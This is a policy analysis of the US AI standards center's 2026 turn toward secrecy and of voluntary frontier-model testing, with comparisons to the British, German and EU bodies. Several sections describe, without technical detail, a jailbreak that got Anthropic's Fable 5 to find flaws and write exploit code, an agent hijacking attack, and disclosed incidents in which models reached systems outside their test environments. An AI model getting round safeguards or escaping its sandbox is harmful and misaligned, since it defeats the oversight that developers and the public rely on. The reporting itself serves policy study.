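The center released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17 (CAISI, 2026) and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's institute on July 23. On November 8 the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. On November 24 the center released its draft guidance on measuring uplift. It has also published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to NIST's news list. The halt therefore does not cover guidance on methods, and it did not stop every model assessment.

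Officials probably stopped the center from publishing what it learns about the leading American models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described the order as applying to reports on the capabilities of leading models. The center also changed how it presented its results. In May, it had listed GPT-5.5's score beside DeepSeek's on every benchmark. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI gave averages for a group of American models without naming them. On average, those models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 exploit tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The averages show that the American models are much better at attacking software, but readers can't tell which of them is the most dangerous.

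The center had not published a separate assessment of an American model for some time before June, which complicates this explanation. It had published such assessments in late 2024, when it and the British institute released joint results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The order may have blocked reports that were about to appear, or it may have confirmed what the center was already doing.

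The timing is also odd. The White House finalized its framework for testing models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the pause was meant to last only until the new system was ready, the center should have been freer to publish after August. But in early December, NIST's news list showed no model assessment newer than its assessment of Kimi K3.

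The center has also stopped publishing findings on propaganda, though the Action Plan specifically asked for them. In 2025 it reported how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. Its summary of the GLM-5.2 results does not mention such narratives, and its Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber skills. Officials may have ordered the change, or the center's small staff may have put cyber tests first.

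### The security argument

Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Criminals could learn from a public report which model to use, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which one to steal. A detailed report might also reveal a way around a model's safeguards. The June order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified set of cyber tests. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

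This is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, at least until the developer has fixed it. It is a weaker reason to withhold a score, and it fits poorly with what the center later published. In July the center announced that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, would help build exploits. An attacker could run that model at home unmonitored, whereas the developer of a closed American model can monitor its users and block them. The American models are more capable, so the government has more to protect, but their developers already publish some test results, including flaws that the British institute found.

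NIST says the center's mission is to lead "unclassified evaluations" and to assess both American and foreign systems. Unclassified results can still be withheld, and none of the center's listed tasks requires it to publish any.

### Closer to the White House

Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence," led to the center's third name. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page that has since been updated, dates the order to September 29, 2026. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human. NIST now has to use nearly the same word for a customer service chatbot, which is a nuisance because the agency's work depends on people meaning the same thing by a term.

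Whom the center reports to could matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story did not identify. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the center. Reuters had reported in October that officials from the center were to move to the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

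Some people think the center would benefit from being closer to the President, which could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit, because the center's expertise had little influence on the summer's decisions. Transformer reported that when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the outcome depended on a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the President. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the models could do, and his office seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but the tests had little effect.

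The case about money is weaker, because Congress sets the center's budget and already has NIST's request for more.

Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced evidence that this has happened. Such changes would be hard to detect under an informal arrangement, because an official could request them by phone and leave no written order. Some White House offices are also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. Cryptographers learned how NIST had accepted Dual_EC_DRBG partly from NIST's own emails, and they might not be able to get similar records from an exempt office.

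### Comparison with 1953

The 1953 dispute between the government and its critics was about whether a powder worked. More tests could settle that question, and they supported the Bureau. The 2026 dispute is about who may see the center's results and who should run the center, which even perfect tests would not settle. No official has publicly said in 2026 that one of the results was wrong.

Anyone with old batteries and some Epsom salt could repeat the Bureau's tests. Outsiders can also check much of the center's work on Chinese models by downloading the models and running public benchmarks. They cannot repeat its tests of unreleased American models, or of released ones with the safety filters removed, because only the developers can provide these versions. The halt seems to apply mainly to these models, so it hides the results that outsiders are least able to reproduce.

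Weeks and Astin both accepted the National Academy of Sciences to judge their dispute. NIST still has an outside visiting committee, but it can only make recommendations. The White House has asked for a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members the President appoints, but that report is about the risks of AI rather than the treatment of the center.

Scientists protested publicly against Astin's dismissal, and many of the Bureau's staff threatened to quit. The criticism in 2026 has been quieter. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts, while the former officials stayed anonymous. The center's staff also have less bargaining power. The Bureau did military research that the government could not easily replace, but the center is small, and the June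 order gave the classified cyber tests to other agencies.

OpenAI, whose models the center tests, called for strengthening it in 2026, just before the Journal reported the halt. Ritchie, the manufacturer who led the attack on the Bureau in 1953, had seen his product fail. Frontier developers have less to fear from the center than Ritchie had from the Bureau, since its reports on their unreleased models stay private. They may therefore support the center without wanting it to publish what it finds.

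Members of Congress from both parties asked the administration to let the center publish, whereas senators in 1953 had mostly pressed the Bureau on Ritchie's behalf. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, on June 26. He agreed that the government needed the NSA's expertise, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked them to let the center work alongside the other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible."

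Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. Khanna (2026) asked him to justify the removal of the directors, the deleted page and the halt, and to say whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He requested answers by September 1. Khanna wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both directors, but other reports describe Fall's departure only as a resignation. In November the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent leader and was publishing no research.

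Some members of Congress want to go further and establish the center by law. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorize $20 million for it and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer argued that a legal basis would protect the center from political influence. A law would make the center harder to abolish, but Congress had established the Bureau by law in 1901, and Weeks could still force out its director. To prevent a repeat of 2026, Congress would also have to limit the reasons for removing the center's director and specify which results the center must publish.

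## Access to frontier models without legal power

Five companies have agreed to let the AI center test their unreleased models, although no law requires them to agree or to keep cooperating.

### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with NIST in August 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and by then the center had renegotiated the first two.

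According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the model can do and not just what it refuses to do. Experts from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the center convenes. Some of the work can be done in classified facilities. The agreements also cover joint research and information sharing, and NIST hopes they will lead to "voluntary product improvements".

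NIST announced no minimum testing period, no penalty for withholding a model, and no duty to delay a launch after a bad result. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the tests. NIST has reported more than 40 evaluations, but not how many each company's models went through or how many led to a change.

The companies themselves reported the few known changes. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking attack could have taken over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That month Anthropic reported that a jailbreak found by American and British government testers had led it to redesign part of its safeguards. These are real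 improvements, but they were less disruptive than postponing a launch, and no public account shows a developer postponing one because of the center's tests alone.

### Why developers agree

The center offers developers knowledge they cannot buy. A company can hire biologists and hackers, but it can't look up what intelligence agencies know about foreign weapons programs. This gives developers a good reason to submit their models for testing but little reason to act on the results, because they have the knowledge either way. A developer that launches a model against the center's advice risks only getting less help next time.

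Developers also care about their reputations. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed that the center test models with major new abilities for two or three weeks before release. They argued that no developer would want to read that it had bypassed federal testing before a wave of cyberattacks. But reputational pressure works best if the public can find out who ignored a warning. The center doesn't publish its results on unreleased models, so a developer could ignore a bad result and hope that nothing goes wrong.

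The government also buys models. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency could refuse to buy a model that the center had not tested, which would give a developer that wanted the contract a reason to wait for the test. This would have less effect on a company that sells mostly to private customers, and the agency might be impatient to get the model.

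Developers who fear harsher rules have a reason to make voluntary testing look successful, and Ball and Frazier think voluntary testing is the approach most likely to prevent mandatory testing. But a company that delays its launch bears the whole loss while its rivals share the benefit, so each company would rather another one delayed.

A less flattering explanation is that the leading companies want the government's protection. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that a partnership with the White House gives them the state's legitimacy and helps them keep competitors out. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations because no lab should make such decisions alone. A developer with this motive might accept a delay only if its rivals also had to wait.

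These motives can be weak. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day more than the old one, and the center finds a flaw that takes 14 days to fix. Fixing it before launch would cost the developer $140 million. The developer believes that launching with the flaw carries a 5 percent chance of an incident that would cost it $1 billion. That expected loss of $50 million is less than the cost of the delay, so the developer launches with the flaw.

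Suppose another agency might respond by taking the model offline for 18 days, costing the developer $180 million. The developer would still launch unless it thought the chance of this was above 50 percent, since 0.5 × $180 million + $50 million = $140 million. The 18 days are real, but the other figures are invented and leave out lasting damage to the developer's reputation.

### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company held back the public release and gave a preview to about 150 organizations that defend computer systems. The White House then began to consider a review system for such models.

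Ball and Frazier doubted that the President had the power to require testing. The most likely legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden had used in 2023 to require AI developers to report on their testing. But they thought the law was a poor fit, because Congress wrote it mainly to secure supplies for national defense. They suggested that the center test the models voluntarily and warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA could then use an emergency fund to help hospitals, towns and others protect themselves, even if the developer changed nothing.

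President Trump also chose a voluntary system but put other agencies in charge. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design it. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems.
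2. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is dangerous enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The order does not mention the AI center, and it lists NIST's director only among the officials to consult. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body like NIST, would judge commercial models. The NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does, but its threshold is classified. A developer therefore may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, and outside experts cannot comment on the criteria as they can on a NIST draft.

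The order says it does not authorize any licensing or compulsory approval. But Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute said a company can decline to hand over its model but "can't decline the label", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. An earlier version of the order asked for 90 days of access. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May because he did not want to slow American companies down.

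Just Security notes that the order counts the 30 days from the release to trusted partners and sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. Many people had taken the 30 days to be a waiting period before public release. A developer could also refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that refusals, a narrow definition of a covered model, or a review too short to find the problems would leave gaps.

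### Eighteen days offline

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, giving Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

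The most detailed account of what followed is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

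If that is right, the government removed a product over something people could already do with competing products. Officials had a possible defense, since they could not know within days whether the same trick would unlock worse behavior, but they published no assessment that would let anyone judge this. Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation.

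Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

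The center's tests before the shutdown had little apparent influence, but it played a larger role afterward. Transformer reported that the center's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. The center also reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public knows of this verdict only through the company whose product was tested, which is a bad position for a neutral laboratory. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the verdict also weakens the case for the ban.

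The dispute was partly a measurement problem. Nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is, so nobody could say in advance which ones justified taking a model offline. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what people can do with other tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it unlock?
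- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that rates a jailbreak of its own model as minor. A scale for jailbreaks is the kind of document that NIST exists to write with industry. The center could test the scale by having several laboratories score the same jailbreaks separately and comparing the results.

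### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had asked for this limit and that it had told the government who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

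This is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model at the government's request. It is weak evidence that the center's testing works, because Transformer found that the center was only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving the model. OpenAI had also already seen Anthropic's example.

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In July, Transformer reported that the center was expected to play a "crucial" role in the new standards. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework gives the center that role, what a company has to do to satisfy the government, or what happens if a company declines.

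### The September accord

By September the administration was under pressure to do more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

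On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of oversight they promised. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor would each check that the monitoring worked, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the arrangement. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

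Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it. In early December the companies agreed to a schedule (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). By December 31 each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The schedule includes no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

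An auditor who checks a company against its own internal standard can find that the company broke its rules, but not that the rules were too weak. The accord provides for outside checks like those under FIPS 140, but not for a body like NIST to set the requirements and validate the results.

The AI center could write a common standard for the auditors, but neither the four promises nor the December dates give it a task. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may instead let the companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards. The accord and the testing agreements also cover different companies. Microsoft agreed to let the center test its models but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with announced testing agreements in May.

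### Did voluntary testing work?

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that all five companies had agreed to give the center access before the government took any model offline, so fear of an export ban cannot be the main reason they agreed. The companies did face other threats. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, Biden's order already required some reporting, and by May 2026 the White House was openly considering a review system. But neither threat required a company to give outsiders a model with its safeguards removed.

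The evidence on what developers do after a test suggests the opposite. Anthropic withdrew its models because of a government order, and OpenAI limited its launch two weeks later. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, help from its staff and substantial computing power. It said these commitments partly reflected existing work, so they were not simply concessions to get its product back. Still, the timing suggests that coercion gets more from a developer than the center can get by asking.

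Critics on the left and right think the result is a licensing system. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The liberal Center for American Progress argues that the administration now decides when companies may release powerful models, without clear authority from Congress. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, considers this worse than formal licensing because an ordinary regulator has to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

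Their description fits June 2026 well. Two companies needed the government's approval, at least in practice, and neither could look up the conditions for getting it. It is less certain that a permanent system exists. The government gave Anthropic an order but only made a request to OpenAI, and the order of June 2 still disclaims licensing. The secret framework might settle the question. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main complaint is that nobody outside the government can check whether the action was legitimate.

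The center has obtained models to test by asking for them, but asking has not been enough to stop a launch. The officials who could stop one did not depend on the center's findings.

### What Congress could change

Two House proposals would strengthen the center. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsors the AI Security and Innovation Act and wrote the draft Great American AI Act with Representative Lori Trahan.

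| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for the center | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million |
| Location | NIST, with a study of moving it | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| New powers | None over developers, but a study of whether it needs more | To license and oversee private auditors of AI models |
| Duty on frontier developers | None | To have a licensed auditor, but not to follow its recommendations |
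| Last known step | Approved by committee, June 2026 | Not yet introduced, July 2026 |

The House Science Committee approved the first bill unanimously. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule stopped members from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Authorization only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

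The second proposal would change much more, because the center would decide who is fit to audit a frontier model. That would partly address a weakness in the September accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor. But Transformer reported that, by July, Democratic objections to the draft's override of state AI laws had nearly ended its chances of passing in the current Congress. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. A bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced.

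Some lawmakers would move the center out of the Department of Commerce, to the Department of Energy, War or State. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault with an American product. Energy also has experience with national security and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. But the center would lose the benefit of NIST's long reputation for neutral measurement. Moving it elsewhere within Commerce would not protect it from the Secretary, who would still be in charge.

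Other proposals address the agencies that do have legal power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centers don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. This job suits NIST because companies that get a powerful model early gain an advantage over others, and the reasons for choosing them are not currently public.

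The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. If officials had to defend a restriction before a judge, they would need better evidence than a conversation about a jailbreak, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could supply that evidence.

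### Would power cost the center its access?

The best argument against making the center a regulator is that developers would tell it less. Companies were willing to describe their weak points to NIST in 2013 partly because NIST could not punish them. Frontier developers now give the center versions of their models without safeguards and discuss flaws they have not fixed. If the center could block a launch, a company's lawyers would want to review every answer first. Even a law that forced developers to hand over their models could hardly make engineers volunteer their concerns about them.

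Ball and Frazier argue that CISA would have to treat what developers share as carefully as it treats reports from security researchers, or developers would conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

This argument was stronger before June. The center's tests already include people from other agencies, and NIST belongs to the same department that took Anthropic's models offline. A developer therefore has to assume that what it tells the center may reach someone with the power to act on it. Anthropic later offered the government more access, so coercion by one part of Commerce did not end cooperation with another. But Anthropic is only one company, it badly needed the controls lifted, and outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers have become more guarded.

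Without legal power, the center depends on the goodwill of the companies it measures, and a company with more to hide has more reason to withhold its model. The Next Web similarly wrote of the June order that a developer in a hurry "can simply opt out".

Congress could separate the power to investigate from the power to restrict, as it did for building disasters. The center could demand access to a model and would have to report its findings, but another body would make any decision about the launch. The separation would protect developers' candor only if they trusted it. The law would therefore need to specify which findings could justify a restriction and let the developer contest them before its model went offline, or soon afterward in an emergency.

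## AI institutes in other countries

Several other governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. Most follow the NIST pattern, with technical staff who ask developers to cooperate and cannot punish those that refuse. The European Union instead gave its AI Office the power to demand access to a model and fine its developer.

| Body | Where it sits | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|
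| UK AI Security Institute | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | None |
| German AI Safety and Security Institute | A temporary unit drawn from two regulators | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines |

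### Britain's institute

The British government founded its institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to break up the department. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, a minister told the Lords that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, warned that such reorganizations take 12 months, long enough for about three generations of frontier models.

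The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, whom its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, already advised on AI. In September she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In Washington, critics worried when the AI center's officials were asked to report informally to the White House. Britain announced its arrangement, which makes it easier to scrutinize, but a prime minister would still be well placed to object to findings he or she disliked.

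AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. According to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, it pays more than the rest of the civil service but less than private companies.

Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times the American center's funding. The Associated Press reported about eight times in November, in a story carried by ABC News. The ratios differ mainly because only Transformer added loan money to the center's regular $10 million, for a total of about $15 million. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 5.7 times $15 million and 8.6 times $10 million. The Associated Press may have reported about eight rather than 8.6 because it rounded or used a different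 exchange rate. The difference between the two reports therefore doesn't show that Britain pulled further ahead between July and November.

### What AISI has produced

AISI's parent department says the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the spring of 2026 and had access agreements with the major frontier developers (DSIT, 2026). The American center reported more than 40 evaluations by May. One figure counts models and the other counts evaluations, so they don't show which body does more testing.

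The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more about what it finds. In December 2025 it released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on how the abilities of leading models were changing in areas such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. It has also published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. AISI found that leading open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use.

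Developers publish system cards to describe a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer found that in the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, developers had credited AISI with finding flaws. This is the best outside evidence of AISI's skill, and it is more convincing than an institute's own count because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. But it doesn't show whether AISI could persuade a company to delay a launch.

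### Seventeen days without access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test unreleased models only if developers agree. Politico reported on September 24, 2026, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly helped to stop the American center from publishing. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official had confirmed the story.

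A senior American official said that the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing models with partners. The official added that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is a reason to give partners access later, and AISI could still have tested the models then. But a test that starts late may finish after the launch, when a flaw is harder to fix.

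Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two times within a month that the company had not submitted a model.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That is exactly the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real interruption was probably longer.

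Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on early access and should develop other work. They suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. NIST's scheme for encryption products works similarly. AISI would need a wider mandate from ministers to do this.

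The AI Security Institute (AISI) has taken a smaller step in the same direction. On October 12 it announced plans to develop best practices with industry that could later inform formal standards. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. NIST has worked this way for decades, and AISI will face the same difficulty when developers and the public want different things.

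### Japan, Singapore and Germany

Japan and Singapore, like Britain, put their institutes outside any regulator. Both are influential in developing test methods. They led two international testing exercises with Britain, and Singapore's institute has written guidance on testing a whole AI system, including its tools and data, not just the model. Little is public about which unreleased models either institute can test, so they offer almost no evidence on how to gain access to such models.

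Germany's National Security Council approved an AI institute on June 8, 2026, and the government announced on August 31 that the institute would start in Berlin. For now it is a "virtual" institute, staffed from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which deals with security, and the Federal Network Agency, which deals with safety. The government describes the institute as non-regulatory but had not chosen its permanent legal form by the end of August.

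Both host agencies are regulators, and Pralle and colleagues think this could discourage developers from working with the institute. The Federal Network Agency is central to Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI Act. A developer might fear that the agency would learn of a flaw through the institute and ask the European Commission to act on it. The paper recommends that the institute share only general findings with the two regulators, and nothing about a particular developer. That would help developers stay candid, but it could leave a regulator unaware of a danger that another part of the government had found.

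Pralle and colleagues also suggest making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government. With the right legislation, it could then pay more than the normal public salary scale and carry unspent money into the next year. Proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to what AISI gets. The American center would benefit from similar freedom over pay.

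### The European alternative

The EU's AI Act put duties on providers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission had to wait another year before it could investigate them or impose fines, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to:

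- request information and documents from a provider
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require the provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk
- fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

All four powers were therefore in force by December 2026, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An amending law that took effect on July 27 also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when one company makes both the model and the system (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). That would cover a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

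A fine this large could change a developer's decision. In the earlier example, a company would lose $140 million by fixing a flaw before launch and expects to lose $50 million by launching with it. If the company's worldwide turnover is $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. The company would do better to fix the flaw before launching if it thought the chance of that fine was above 7.5 percent, because 0.075 × $1.2 billion = $90 million, the difference between the two losses. In practice the chance of a fine would have to be higher, since regulators rarely impose the maximum. The flaw would also have to involve a breach of the Act.

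The AI Office still needs staff who can use the access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. AISI, which cannot issue fines, already has over 100 technical staff.

The Act also applies only to models that companies put on the European market. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to some American organizations, so the AI Office probably had no right to demand access to it. A developer can keep a dangerous model away from European testers by not selling it in Europe, though that also keeps it away from most European users.

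### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was its first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

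Laboratories that measure physical quantities have long checked one another by testing the same sample. The network's joint tests are an early attempt to do something similar for AI. The members ran the first in November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second, in which they tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third covered AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

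The published lists of participants in the second and third tests include every member except the United States. But the American center hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the network used the center's draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, as a starting point for its first best-practice document, completed in July 2026. In February 2026, NIST said the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The United States therefore still influences how other countries test AI, although Britain now coordinates the work.

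Members also published their own advice alongside the document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute recommended first identifying the decision a test will inform and the result that would change it. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. By that standard, the American center could publish more about American models than it does now.

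### What gets an institute access

AISI lost its access in September while its budget, staff and reputation stayed much the same, which is the best evidence on this question. Money and technical standing may have persuaded developers to work with AISI at first, but they did not preserve its access when Washington objected. A large budget isn't necessary either, since the American center had agreements with five developers on a small fraction of AISI's budget. Money seems to matter more for what testers find once they have access to a model.

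Closeness to ministers did not prevent the interruption, which came two months after AISI was assigned to the prime minister's office. Burnham met Trump at the United Nations two days before Politico's report. AISI's closeness to ministers may have helped to end the interruption, but neither government has explained the reversal.

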